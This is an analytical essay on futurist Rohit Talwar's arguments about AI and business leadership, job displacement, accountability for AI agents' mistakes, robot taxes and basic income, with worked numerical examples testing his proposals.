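# Rohit Talwar's arguments on AI ethics, governance and responsible leadership

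## Who Rohit Talwar is and how he reasons about the future

Rohit Talwar is a futurist, speaker and author, and the chief executive of Fast Future, a British firm he founded in 1999. Since the mid-2010s he has argued that the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on people depend on the choices of business leaders and governments, who should make them early and with people at the centre. In Literal Humans' undated podcast *Featuring Rohit Talwar, Founder and CEO of Fast Future*, he attributed society's failure to get more out of existing technology to "choices we've made as a society". According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Rohit Talwar, MBA*, he took a degree in electronics and computer science at Keele in 1984 and worked on AI research at British Telecom for two years, before a long spell in management consulting.

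Fast Future sells keynote speeches, executive education, research and consulting, and publishes books read mostly by people in business. Its clients are companies, governments, investors and associations; the Lifeboat Foundation lists the UK government, Heathrow Airport and Microsoft among them. Most biographies of Talwar are marketing material. Speakers Associates' *Rohit Talwar* praises him and includes a booking form and a fee of £10,001 to £35,000, and the International Institute of Communications' *Rohit Talwar* repeats the firm's description of itself almost word for word. Global Gurus' *World's Top 30 Futurist Professionals for 2026* (2026) ranks him second in the world, but public votes count towards the ranking. The counts of his speeches (1,500 in one biography, over 2,000 in another) presumably come from him.

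Talwar works in foresight, the professional practice of exploring several possible futures to improve decisions made now. Practitioners usually use scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of possible futures. Planners use them to test plans rather than to predict what will happen. Public bodies use scenarios too. The UK Commission for Employment and Skills' *The Future of Work Key Findings* describes four for British work in 2030 and the skills each would require.

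Two more terms recur in his work on AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Talwar can use "AGI" loosely. He gave a keynote on AGI and finance at a conference in Turku in June 2025, and the summary in the Finland Futures Research Centre's *Futuuri* distinguishes AGI by its ability to gather huge amounts of data from many sources, reflect on them and make decisions, which is a lower standard than matching people at most intellectual work.

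### The books

Fast Future publishes Talwar's books, and nearly all of them have several authors, so a line in them can rarely be attributed to him alone. In *The Future of Business*, Talwar, Wells and Koury (2015) collected the views of 60 contributors on change in general. A team of five followed with two books in 2017. One was wholly about AI, and the other, Talwar, Wells and colleagues' *The Future Reinvented* (2017), covers AI alongside blockchain, Brexit and the car industry. Fast Future's *A Very Human Future* (2018), the release for the next book, names Talwar as lead author with Steve Wells, Alexandra Whittington and Helena Calle, and describes the future as "not one, but many". Two collections of pandemic scenarios came out in 2020 and 2021. His later statements on AI come mainly from interviews and talks.

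Talwar does not seem to have published a book on AGI that he once had in progress and that would clarify much about his views. The Lifeboat Foundation lists *The Future of AI – Pathways to Artificial General Intelligence* as forthcoming, but a search for the title turns up no publisher's page, shop listing or review. *Fast Future Book*, the library service hoopla's list of the series, has three volumes, none on AGI. His Speakers Associates biography, recent enough to cite a 2025 ranking, does not mention the book either. It may only be delayed, since Fast Future's titles tend to come out later than announced. The World Government Summit's *Rohit Talwar* gave spring 2016 as the release date for *A Very Human Future*, which came out two and a half years after that. For now, readers have to piece together his views on AGI from remarks he made on stage or on air.

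Talwar makes his written case mainly in Fast Future's 2017 book *Beyond Genuine Stupidity: Ensuring AI Serves Humanity*. It collects 26 short articles by Talwar, Wells, Whittington, April Koury and Maria Romero, all of whom worked for the firm. Talwar and Romero edited the book and wrote its introduction, which addresses "the business leaders of today and tomorrow", people whose lives AI might affect, and interested onlookers. The book has four parts, on society, major industries, business, and jobs and the economy. The part on industries is by far the longest, with eleven articles, three of them about law firms. One article in the part on society has superintelligent machines in its title.

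In the introduction, Talwar and Romero place themselves between two camps. One regards AI as another over-hyped technology, while the other thinks it could remake the world and sees humanity choosing between a release of human potential and the effective end of life on the planet. They agree with the second camp about AI's importance, calling it unlike any earlier technology, but say it is far too early to know how far or how fast it will spread. They conclude that leaders need a forward-looking and "holistic" approach, meaning one that covers schools, jobs, taxes and mental health as well as the technology.

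The title of *Beyond Genuine Stupidity* plays on "artificial intelligence". Talwar, Wells and colleagues (2017) use "genuine stupidity" to describe people's "narrow, short-term and alarmist thinking". Narrow or short-term thinking is easy to recognize in a firm that looks only at its own sector, or only at next year's costs, and so misses most of what AI does to it. "Alarmist" is harder to apply because it criticizes a warning's tone without giving readers a way to tell an exaggerated warning from a sound one, which matters most for extreme risks.

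### From signs of change to a tested plan

Talwar and Romero open *The Future Reinvented* by complaining that most people plan for the future they expect, which is unlikely to arrive. Talwar described his remedy in June 2022 in *The Human-Centered Future*, an episode of The Futurists podcast co-hosted by the futurist Brett King.

Talwar gave the example of a session he had just been designing for a client. For six weeks beforehand, the client's staff would make short videos of changes they saw in the world. Once a week they would also research a topic of their choice for no more than ten minutes, then chat about it with colleagues. By the time of the session, they would be done with most of the "it won't change" arguments and would have begun to ask what the changes meant for them.

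In the session, participants combine signs of change. Talwar's example combined AI that reads emotions with the large number of socially awkward people who want a partner. The dating app might disappear, and two people's AI systems might talk to each other and arrange the meeting. The group builds scenarios from such combinations, reviews the data behind them, and tests the firm's current strategy against each scenario. They ask where the plan works, where it fails, and what the firm would do in every scenario or only in some.

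Talwar added two precautions because he has seen good sessions have no lasting effect. No senior manager may walk in afterwards and say "and now back to the real world". Participants must also apply what they learned to a concrete piece of their own work within 48 to 72 hours, excluding weekends, with check-ins to follow. He allowed that the whole exercise might fit into a day, so the six weeks applied to one session and are not a fixed requirement.

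One rule is that participants may not write that something "will happen". Talwar said that futurists who talk this way are largely wrong, because nobody can be sure of the second-, third- or fourth-order effects of a change (the consequences of its consequences) or of how organisations will respond. A story he told in the same interview supports his point. Some thirty years earlier he had worked with publishers of the Yellow Pages, who wanted to know how to stop their customers using the internet, and he had met people in the same trade again that week. The printed book has all but vanished in places, but Talwar called the businesses "phenomenally profitable", so a futurist who had told the publishers that the internet would put them out of business would have been wrong.

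His other reason is that people who are told "This will destroy you" feel threatened and look for reasons why the example does not apply to them. So he tells clients that doing nothing is a legitimate first response, and persuades most of them with examples of what other firms are already doing. He reckoned that exploring the future is now only about a tenth of his work. The rest is helping people deal with it, which includes his advice to managers.

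### A worked case

An imaginary retailer has 400 people answering customers' questions. It plans to hand nearly all of that work to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and to close its call centre within two years. Its staff come up with three scenarios.

In "trusted machines", the agents work well and customers like them, so the plan succeeds. In "a duty to answer", the agents work about as well, but new rules make the retailer liable for every wrong promise the agents make and entitle each customer to a human on request. The plan fails badly because the staff who could have taken those calls have gone. In "agents on both sides", customers send their own AI to haggle over refunds. Contacts multiply, nearly all between machines, and the few customers who still telephone have the hardest problems. The plan partly works. The retailer needs fewer staff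 than today, but they must be more skilled.

Some steps make sense in all three scenarios, such as keeping a record of what the agents tell customers and retaining a core of experienced staff, but closing the call centre makes sense in only one. The retailer might therefore automate routine questions now, keep the building, and agree on what evidence would justify going further. Under the three-day rule, the manager responsible for next year's staffing budget would revise it that week.

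The exercise usefully revealed the original plan's assumption that no customer would ever have a right to deal with a human, without anyone having to predict the law.

### What the method leaves out

Deciding between the two plans is another matter. Suppose the retailer's accountants estimate the yearly gain or loss from each, compared with today:

| Scenario | Full automation | Partial automation |
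|---|---|---|
| Trusted machines | +£10m | +£5m |
| A duty to answer | −£6m | +£2m |
| Agents on both sides | +£2m | +£3m |

If the directors give "trusted machines" an 80 per cent chance and the others 10 per cent each, full automation is worth an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = £7.6m a year, compared with £4.5m for the partial plan. If they give "a duty to answer" a 60 per cent chance and the others 20 per cent each, full automation loses an average of £1.2m a year and the partial plan gains £2.8m. The better plan therefore depends on the probabilities, even though the scenarios are the same, and Talwar's method, as he described it, has no step for assigning them.

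A board can refuse to guess and choose the plan with the least bad worst case, here the partial one. This is reasonable when nobody knows the odds. It works poorly as a general habit because it gives a one-in-a-thousand disaster the same weight as one with an even chance of happening, so the board can't rank the dangers it lists. The method also depends on who comes up with the scenarios. Staff who have done ten minutes of research may never think of the one that ruins the firm.

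Nobody can score Talwar's three scenarios for accuracy afterwards either, because he offers none of them as a prediction. By contrast, a study of jobs in 2030 that the Oxford Martin School (2017) announced with Pearson and Nesta made a forecast that people can check in 2030. Its researchers combined expert judgement with machine learning, and forecast that one in five workers were in occupations facing a high likelihood of decline. In the interview, Talwar gave no count of plans changed or losses avoided that might be used to judge the scenarios instead.

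Talwar would reply, as he did about "will happen", that deeper effects can't be predicted, so the value lies in getting people to think flexibly. This is a good argument against confident single forecasts, but a weaker one against probabilities, since a forecaster who says "30 per cent" has already admitted to being unsure. Scenario writers also have to guess at the deeper effects. Talwar's better defence is that he recommends experiments as well as scenarios. Unlike a scenario, an experiment can fail, and the firm can learn from that. He compares a business to a dancer who does not know the music and can learn only by getting on the floor. *A Very Human Future* likewise calls for experiments, on the grounds that nobody knows whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates.

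Talwar has not always kept to his own rule, so some of his forecasts can be checked. In *The shape of jobs to come*, a report for a government science campaign, Talwar and Hancock (2010) said that building scenarios was beyond their scope and sketched an "expected" 2030 instead. They predicted economic turbulence until 2020 and a more stable decade afterwards. By June 2022, Talwar was pointing to falling markets, grain shortages and energy crises as signs that post-war institutions were failing. He and Hancock had also expected "no major new multi-nation global conflicts", which is vague enough that people could disagree about whether the war in Ukraine counts.

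The report's sourcing was also criticised. Corbyn (2010), in *'Misleading' science career report criticised*, quoted Jonathan Mendel, a geographer at the University of Dundee, who objected that some sections cited only Wikipedia and that significant passages repeated their sources word for word. The department that commissioned the report called it a "speculative look" that did not inform policy. Talwar replied that citing websites, news reports and blogs was accepted practice in horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change. That is a reasonable defence of using such sources to spot early signs, but it does not address the complaint about copying.

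Talwar made more dated forecasts in September 2026, at a start-up summit in Moscow. *Futurist outlines an AI vision* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he expected China to be able to sell humanoid robots for $1,000 or less, and predicted that every student would have a personal AI within three to eight years. Anyone can check the student forecast by 2034. Some of the certainty in the reported forecasts may not be Talwar's own, since PrimaMedia's *Код 2035* credits its account of the same talk to the press service of the Russian bank Sber.

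## What he asks of business leaders

Talwar states his advice to managers most clearly in *Leadership development challenge*, an article for the training website TrainingZone. It probably dates from about 2017. The byline gives his firm as "FFP", presumably Fast Future Publishing, the name in an undated biography of him in Executive Support Magazine. That magazine published his articles from May 2017 to July 2018. His everyday example of AI is predictive text, which also suggests he wrote the article well before ChatGPT.

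Talwar's argument starts from the risk that rivals will install similar automation. Suppose a retailer cuts the cost of answering a customer from £5 to £1. Once its competitors buy similar software, they can lower their prices too, and customers end up with most of the saving. The firms also start to sound alike. Talwar calls this commoditisation, meaning that buyers see different firms' products as interchangeable and choose on price. He thinks a firm's human element is what still sets it apart, so leaders should choose carefully which roles to automate and not decide on the "bottom line" alone.

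Rivals with the same software cancel out each other's advantage, but a firm that refuses to automate is still at a disadvantage, because a retailer that spends £5 on each call has to charge more than the others. The argument therefore supports automating and then offering something extra, which is a weaker conclusion than that a firm should keep its staff. Rivals can hire people too, often from the firm itself. A team that has worked together for years is harder to copy, but it only helps if customers will pay for the difference. They probably will when choosing a funeral director, but probably won't when renewing a parking permit.

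Talwar argues that how far a firm should automate depends on its goals, priorities, resources and values, and on where it wants people in service, innovation and sales. It can use AI to automate a single task or a whole department, such as customer service. He gives no test for choosing, so two similar retailers could both follow his advice even if one closed its call centre and the other kept it.

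### The practical demands

Talwar wants the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the heads of business units to make the decision, rather than leave it to the IT department as many firms would, because he considers it strategic. This is sensible, since an IT department can judge whether the software works but not whether the firm's customers should talk to people. He suggests that executives learn from industry associations, firms that have already experimented, science and technology graduates on internships, and vendors. Vendors' advice needs the most caution, because they earn more when a firm automates more.

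Talwar argues that staff at every level should learn how AI works, and that some may need training, similar to cultural or sensitivity training, to get used to working alongside it. He also calls for retraining and emotional support for people whose jobs AI disrupts, such as a senior manager facing this for the first time in their career. In *TJ interviews*, he doubted that more technology would help people stressed by too much screen time, so he probably doesn't mean support from an app.

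In the TrainingZone article, the human resources (HR) department, or a new "Department of Humanity", would help staff develop skills such as empathy, creativity and communication, so that the business gets the most from people and machines together. Talwar does not give the department a say in which roles are cut, money for people who lose them, or the power to delay a project, so it is in effect a training department. *THE RISE OF THE ROBOT* (Talwar, Wells and colleagues, 2018) similarly focuses on learning and development departments.

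His other advice to HR is in tension with the department's role as guardian of the human element, because it could lead HR to let software judge staff. In *Rethinking Work and Jobs in the Exponential Era*, an excerpt from the 2017 book, Talwar, Wells and Whittington (2021) ask HR directors how they are using technology to automate tasks such as performance management and so free up time for strategy.

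### When looking after staff costs money

Most of these demands are commercial advice. Talwar recommends executive ownership, digital literacy and training in soft skills largely because they make a project more likely to succeed. He says digital projects typically fail because firms neglect people and culture, though he cites no evidence.

Of the things Talwar asks of business leaders, supporting people who lose their jobs comes closest to an ethical duty. He calls for compassion towards them and asks what responsibilities employers have, but does not answer the question. He also warns against automating without regard for employees, though the harms he names are mostly to the firm. He says it would be "bad internal PR at the least" and might badly damage the firm's appeal to customers and its local reputation.

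Suppose an insurer can replace 300 claims staff who cost £30,000 each, saving £9m a year. The software costs £2m a year, and losing customers who dislike it costs another £1m, so the insurer gains £6m a year. Retraining and counselling the dismissed staff would cost £10,000 each, a one-off £3m. If that support protects more than £3m of goodwill, it is both decent and profitable. But if customers never learn how the staff were treated, it might protect only £500,000. Talwar's commercial reasons would then favour dismissing the 300 without support, though a duty to them would still apply. He presumably wants the insurer to pay, but he never says how much profit a firm should give up.

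Damage to a company's reputation is also a poor guide to who needs help. Closing the largest office in a small town brings reporters and angry customers. Dismissing 300 people who work from home across the country may bring neither, although each of them has lost as much.

Talwar, Wells and Whittington go further in *The AI revolution*, a longer version of the article that is also undated. They write that the public cannot bear the cost of widespread unemployment alone and that people will almost certainly expect private industry to contribute. They suggest that firms could pay for adult retraining, help new local businesses, support a basic income, or offer a pension designed around the gradual automation of jobs. The pension is the most interesting of these because a firm that expects AI to take over certain work in five to ten years could start setting money aside while it still employs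 the staff. They also imagine insurance against automation, but the workers at risk would have to pay for it themselves.

All of this is voluntary, and Talwar's own argument about commoditisation implies that firms can least afford it in the markets that worry him. If rivals sell much the same thing and compete on price, a firm that pays for pensions and retraining has higher costs than one that doesn't. Talwar and his co-authors do raise the possibility that governments will compel firms to pay, which would at least bind every competitor equally.

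### Who answers for an agent's mistake

At the Moscow Startup Summit on 29 September 2026, Talwar said he expected AI to transform small companies and creative industries especially fast, while the human factor, security concerns and fear of risk would slow large corporations. According to Gibson, he said business leaders do not mind staff using AI for reports and data analysis. When agents automate whole workflows and make decisions, however, leaders worry about who is responsible if something goes wrong and why the firm needs them if AI decides.

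The Russian coverage of the talk came from an interested party, the bank Sber, which organised the summit with the Moscow government. Псковская Лента Новостей's *Футуролог рассказал, как ИИ изменит бизнес, роботов, медицину, образование и космос* credits Sber, as PrimaMedia does, and Gibson's English text matches the article almost line by line. Коммерсантъ's *Сбер помогает строить сильную инновационную экономику в стране* (2026) reports that the bank used the summit to expand its work with five start-ups, several of them with medical technology for Sber's own products. In December, according to Коммерсантъ's *Россия по причине ограничений научилась делать суверенный ИИ* (2026), a senior Sber executive explained how a salon owner could train an agent to phone clients and then offer it to other salons. The published accounts of the talk contain only Talwar's questions. Sber's interest doesn't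 make the quotation false, but its press office chose which remarks to pass on and may have left out an answer he gave on stage.

Suppose a retailer's AI agent promises a customer a £900 refund that the firm's rules forbid. Before the agent went live, the retailer should have put a named manager in charge of it, with authority over its instructions and budget. To establish who was responsible for the mistake, that manager needs records of the instructions, the software version, the customer's messages and each step the agent took. Without them, nobody can tell whether the vendor's model misread a clear rule, the retailer wrote the rule badly, or an employee approved the refund without looking.

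The manager also needs the right to stop the agent without asking someone whose bonus depends on the agent. Without that right or records, the manager is only there to take the blame. The retailer has to keep enough staff to take over the agent's work, or stopping the agent will also stop the service. Finally, the retailer needs to know whether it must honour the promise, and its contract with the vendor should settle whether it can recover the money.

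Specialists disagree about whether to look for one responsible person. In Открытые системы's *Вкалывают роботы, отвечает человек* (2026), Egor Stolyarov, an IT executive at the airport services firm Sheremetyevo Handling, argued that a firm can delegate everything except responsibility. Nobody can punish an AI for a serious failure, he said, so a human is responsible at the end of every chain of agents. The summary of Ведомости's *Эксперты обсудили ответственность за ошибки в рекомендациях ИИ-агентов* (2026), in which experts discussed the same problem, describes the search for a single culprit as a dead end. The two positions are compatible if the firm names one person in advance to answer for the agent and divides the cost of a mistake among everyone who contributed to it.

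Naming a person does not give them time to think, though. A manager who approves 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Limiting the agent's powers would help more, for instance by letting it refund up to £50 and sending anything larger to a person. РИА Новости's *Нужно задать границы полномочий ИИ-агентов, заявил Мишустин* (2026) reports that Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, has called for government and business to set limits on AI agents' powers.

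Talwar only partly addresses who should be accountable for an AI system's mistakes. His TrainingZone article gives senior executives the decision to adopt AI, but the person who approves a system may not be the one who answers for a bad refund two years later. Neither version of the article covers records, a right to stop the system or liability. In the longer version, Talwar and colleagues also describe arrangements with no obvious person to hold accountable, such as decentralised autonomous organisations, which exist entirely in software and need no employees, and driverless cars that own themselves and share their earnings with the manufacturer. They note that the legal status of the software organisations is unclear but don't discuss it further.

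Managers who worry about losing their jobs can be partly reassured, because a firm needs people to take responsibility for its AI agents, though it may need fewer managers than it has now. That worry also gives them a motive to keep asking who is responsible, whether or not the question troubles them. A firm can find out if it does by settling the question and seeing whether they still object.

### His claims about jobs and human skills

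In the TrainingZone article, Talwar cites an estimate from unnamed analysts that 80 per cent of current jobs could disappear within 20 years. He uses it to show leaders how much is at stake, without endorsing it. In the book excerpt, Talwar and colleagues cite much lower figures from named sources. A 2013 Oxford study put 47 per cent of US workers in jobs at high risk of automation, and a 2016 McKinsey report found that existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5 per cent of jobs. McKinsey also expected automation to take more than two decades to reach half of all work activities, which is hard to reconcile with losing 80 per cent of jobs within 20 years.

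Losing 80 per cent of jobs over 20 years at a steady rate means losing 7.7 per cent of the remaining jobs each year. If the losses had begun in 2017, more than half of jobs would be gone by now, and nothing like that has happened. The losses could still come late, but if they started now, they would have to run at nearly 14 per cent a year to reach 80 per cent by 2037.

Employers expect far fewer job losses. IBM's *What AI means for the future of work* cites the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, which forecast 92 million jobs displaced and 170 million created by 2030. IBM attributes both figures to AI, although the Forum also counted other causes, such as ageing populations and the move to green energy. The losses come to about 8 per cent of the jobs covered over five years, which is roughly what the 80 per cent estimate implies for a single year. Employers also expect nearly two new jobs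 for each one lost, whereas Talwar had relayed a projection of three or more lost for each one created.

The 2026 data do not show mass replacement either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) gives the rise in output per hour over the year to the third quarter. If machines were taking over 8 per cent of jobs a year while the economy grew, output per hour should be rising much faster, unless the displaced workers were moving straight into less productive work. Some investors still expect a sudden change. Business Today's *AI could replace 80% of jobs in 5 years* (2025) reports that Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, expects AI to be capable of 80 per cent of economically valuable work within five years, but firms may take much longer to use that capability.

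Young workers may already be losing out. Personnel Today reported in June 2025 that entry-level openings had fallen by nearly a third since late 2022, although AI was not the only change employers faced in that period. The newsletter Natural 20 describes a Stanford study that found a 13 per cent drop in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. If firms are adjusting by hiring fewer beginners, Talwar's demands miss the people most affected, because retraining and consoling dismissed staff does not help graduates who were never hired.

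Talwar also wrote that it would be "some time" before AI could outperform people in problem solving, creativity, negotiation, collaborative design, conflict resolution and crisis response. He gave no date, but in mathematics that time is over. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude settled a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, November 2026) discusses a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Its three human authors wrote that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

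The same model did worse at ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

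So Talwar's claim no longer holds for problems with a clear right answer, but it still has some support where the work includes deciding what matters. Neither the proofs nor Epoch AI's tasks provide much evidence about negotiation, conflict resolution or crisis response. For a manager choosing which roles to keep, Epoch AI's most useful finding may be that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A firm that lets an agent choose between its own draft and an employee's could end up with the worse one.

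## What he asks of governments and society

Only a government can make every competitor bear the same costs, and the 2017 book gives governments many tasks. Fast Future's summary lists education, retraining, guaranteed basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work), robot taxes on firms that replace workers with machines, help for new ventures and research, and the effects of AI on mental health. The fullest short account is an opinion piece of 23 March 2018 by five Fast Future authors, Talwar, Wells, Whittington, Koury and Helena Calle. It covers five issues from the book: jobs, reskilling, basic income, robot taxes, and the ethics and ownership of AI. It may be adapted from the chapter "Artificial Intelligence – Five Societal Priorities".

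On jobs, the five accuse AI vendors of first selling the technology as a way to cut headcount and then, once that became contentious, as a way to free people for creative work. The five think most employers are simply cutting costs. They want governments to use the method Talwar uses with firms, modelling several levels of unemployment, including extreme ones, and taking now whatever steps make sense in all of them.

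### Education, retraining and new firms

The 2018 piece calls existing retraining "woeful" and asks for an "exponential increase", arguing that schools and colleges already have the buildings and that trainers are not scarce. It also says children should learn more collaboration, conflict resolution and scenario thinking. It gives no budget, number of places or date, so a minister could accept its proposals and still do very little.

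In *How the end of jobs could liberate future generations*, Talwar and Whittington start from the most severe forecast, in which automation affects 80 to 90 per cent of jobs. They ask what would then justify compulsory schooling, and imagine lawyers teaching civics and scientists taking children to run experiments on local waste sites. They also cite UNESCO's estimate that the world must recruit almost 70 million teachers by 2030. The estimate is evidence of a teacher shortage, but it doesn't show that redundant lawyers would accept a teacher's pay.

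By September 2026, Talwar had proposed a way to pay for adult education. According to Gibson, he told the Moscow summit that most schools and universities use their facilities less than a third of the time. Under his proposal, everyone could learn for free and then pay a percentage of their income for life. If one person in each class became a millionaire, a large part of the money would go to educating the next generation.

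The scheme can cover its costs, at least with invented figures. Teaching a class of 30 costs £20,000 a student, or £600,000 in total, and each graduate pays 1 per cent of income for 40 years. Twenty-nine of them earn £30,000 a year and repay £348,000 between them, while the thirtieth earns £1m a year and repays £400,000, leaving a surplus of £148,000. But the scheme depends on the thirtieth student, who would have done better to borrow the £20,000 from a bank. A voluntary scheme would tend to lose the high earners it most needs, and a compulsory one is in effect an income tax. Both also share a weakness of income tax that worries Talwar elsewhere, because if AI pushes wages down, repayments fall just as more people need retraining.

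The other measures are less developed. Talwar and his co-authors would spend some robot-tax revenue on start-ups, and in Moscow he said China supports one-person companies because it is "obsessed" with keeping people in work. Mental health comes up mostly as something that would suffer if nothing were done, or as something for basic-income trials to measure. The most concrete suggestion is that schools teach mindfulness and ways of looking after one's mental health, which may help pupils but would not help a 50-year-old who has just lost a job.

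### Robot taxes and who would pay them

The chapter "Taxing the Robots – Far Sighted or Fanciful?" came out as an article in several versions, including New Business' *Taxing the Robots* (2017), which has no byline. A longer version is by Talwar, Wells and Whittington, who credit the idea of taxing robots to Britain's Labour Party and say it may not be "the ultimate answer". They urge governments to prepare by first simulating how automation might affect employment in different countries and working out what public services would then cost, and to consider new taxes only if existing ones fall short. The article, as Diana (2017) quotes it, still calls a government "reckless" if it does not think about the problem.

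Governments have good reason to worry about revenue. Income tax and national insurance made up 42 per cent of UK tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, so a country that loses many jobs also loses much of the money it would use to support the unemployed.

An example with invented numbers shows how a robot tax might help. A firm replaces ten clerks, each earning £30,000 a year, with software. Each clerk paid £5,000 a year in tax and now draws £5,000 in benefits, so the state is £100,000 worse off. The firm saves £300,000 in wages and spends £200,000 on the software, so its profit rises by £100,000. Ordinary corporation tax at 25 per cent recovers £25,000. A robot tax of another 20 per cent on the extra profit, the form the 2018 piece describes, recovers £20,000 more, which still leaves the state £55,000 short.

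To close the gap, the robot tax would have to take 75 per cent of the extra profit. Together with corporation tax, that would leave the firm with none of the extra profit and no reason to buy the software. The price-cutting that Talwar warns managers about could also leave no extra profit to tax. A flat charge of £2,000 for each job replaced would still bring in £20,000, but it would stop a firm from buying software that saved it only £15,000 a year. The usual objection to robot taxes is that they can block investment like this, which would have made the country slightly richer.

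Another objection is that nobody can say what a robot is. Shiller (2017), in *Taxing robots?*, took this difficulty seriously but did not rule out modest taxes during a transition. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence and Robots* (2021) assesses options ranging from making the AI itself a taxpayer to restricting what automated businesses can deduct. Talwar, Wells and Whittington, in *Should we start taxing robots before we reach unemployment?*, avoid defining a robot. They suggest that AI could set each firm's tax bill from its sector, location, number of employees, and revenue or profit per employee. Firms would get credit for training staff, helping start-ups and creating work among suppliers, and perhaps for the tax that former employees pay in better jobs.

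This formula also has a problem with definitions. A hedge fund with 20 staff and enormous profits would look heavily automated even if its staff did all their work by telephone. The proposal aims for the "fairest and most transparent system", yet its algorithm is expected to keep learning from how firms try to reduce their bills. A finance director could not work out next year's tax from rules that change in response to what the firm does.

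Some economic research supports a carefully designed tax. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent and equipment and software at about 5 per cent after its 2017 reforms. Bill Gates similarly complained in August 2026 that an employer pays payroll tax on a new employee but can usually write off a robot straight away (Fortune, 2026). Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, found in an economic model that a government should tax robots until workers who are too far into routine careers to retrain have retired. This fits Talwar's idea of a temporary tax better than it fits a permanent source of money for schools.

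Most opponents of a robot tax have a different tax in mind from Talwar's. The IEA, a free-market think tank, argues in *Robot tax would damage UK investment* (2018) that technology creates jobs as well as destroying them. Goryachev quotes the International Federation of Robotics, whose members sell robots, objecting that Gates's proposal would tax "production tools instead of their profits". Talwar and his colleagues' 2018 version taxes profits. Somers's *The case for taxing robots* describes a debate in which even the speaker against a robot tax agreed that taxation should shift from labour towards capital. Raising corporation tax, which Talwar lists as an option, would do that without anyone having to count robots.

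Talwar and his co-authors predicted in 2017 that robot taxes were unlikely within two to five years but "could well be commonplace" in industrial nations by 2030. They were right about the first few years, but the 2030 prediction looks doubtful with three years to go. South Korea came closest, but its 2017 proposal only restricted tax deductions for investing in automation, as ICAS's *Taxing times for robots?* explains.

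### Two alternatives and a basic income

The 2018 piece criticises opponents for offering no substantive alternatives, but it describes two that others have suggested. Under "deferred redundancy", displaced workers would stay on full pay until they found another job. This would protect them well but make firms wary of hiring. Under "total employment responsibility", a firm whose turnover equals a millionth of national GDP would have to ensure the employment of a millionth of the workforce.

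Taken literally, the second rule would require more workers than exist. In an economy of 30 workers, a farmer sells £1m of wheat to a miller, who sells £2m of flour to a baker, who sells £3m of bread. GDP is £3m, the value of the bread, but turnover adds up to £6m, so the three firms together would have to employ 60 people. In a column for a Canadian news site from about 2018, Talwar also lets a firm count the time its suppliers spend serving it, which fixes the problem in this example, though he may not have noticed the problem. If each business has ten workers, the miller can count the farmer's ten and the baker can count everyone, so all three meet their quotas exactly. Real firms vary far more, and a fuel wholesaler with a huge turnover and a small staff would still have to find work for thousands of people.

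Basic income is the most expensive item on the list. Talwar and his co-authors want governments to work together on trials and measure the effects on cost, economic activity, crime, domestic violence and mental health. Trials can measure some of these effects, but not what happens when a whole country pays for the scheme, because the money in a small trial comes mostly from people outside it. The robot tax in the example above raised £2,000 for each worker replaced. A basic income of £10,000 would cost five times that for the replaced worker alone, and everyone still in work would receive it too.

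The column also sketches four futures, which allow a rough test of the robot tax by Talwar's own method.

| Scenario | Jobs | Robot taxes |
|---|---|---|
| The New Boom | Firms keep most staff and new work appears quickly | Not needed |
| Constant Transition | Losses, then a recovery | Help to fund benefits, then end |
| Government Takes Control | Losses come faster than expected | Fail because firms avoid them |
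| Wild Frontiers | Heavy losses | Few governments introduce them |

Talwar says the purpose of the four scenarios is to find policies that might work in any of them, but he doesn't sort his own policies by that test. Robot taxes clearly succeed in only one scenario. Retraining helps in the first two and would probably do no harm in the others, so on his reasoning it should come first.

### Bias, transparency, power and coordination

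Talwar seems to have made no specific proposal on algorithmic bias, where an automated system's results are systematically unfair to a group of people. This is a gap in his argument for putting people at the centre, since someone can lose out on a job or a loan because of bias even when the economy as a whole loses no jobs.

He has said more about transparency, or openness about how an AI system reaches its results, who runs it and for what purpose. In the undated Literal Humans podcast, discussing a Bloomberg article on opaque algorithms, he said that "true transparency and true participation in society" require people to "push back on all capitalist thinking". The show notes include neither his reasoning nor a proposed rule. He probably meant that firms keep their systems secret because it is profitable, which is often true. But governments that run no business also keep secrets, and capitalist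 countries already make companies publish accounts and list ingredients. A law requiring lenders to explain refusals would be a much smaller step than changing the economic system, and easier to pass. The remark is also far more radical than anything in his advice to managers.

His main concern about concentrated power is who profits. In June 2022 he told The Futurists that if AI came to run everything, society would have to settle "who pays for it" and "who gets the money from it". The robot-tax articles describe large companies blocking reform and predict that India will adopt such taxes late because its biggest firms have political power.

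The boldest remedy in this material is for governments to nationalise the intellectual property in AI (the patents and other rights) and license it back to firms. The 2018 piece reports this argument without endorsing it. In Talwar's "Government Takes Control" scenario, each year's rights go into a fund in which every citizen holds a share. The state keeps 30 to 50 per cent of the royalties, and the payments to citizens gradually replace unemployment benefit and basic income. Paying 60 million people £5,000 a year, with the state keeping 40 per cent, would take £500bn in royalties every year. A government that lived on this income would also lose money whenever it banned a harmful product, so moving power from firms to the state would not make that power any easier to check.

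The same piece reports growing support for state regulation and predicts that the regulator will need its own AI, because humans will soon be unable to follow what most AIs are doing. It does not say who would check the regulator's AI.

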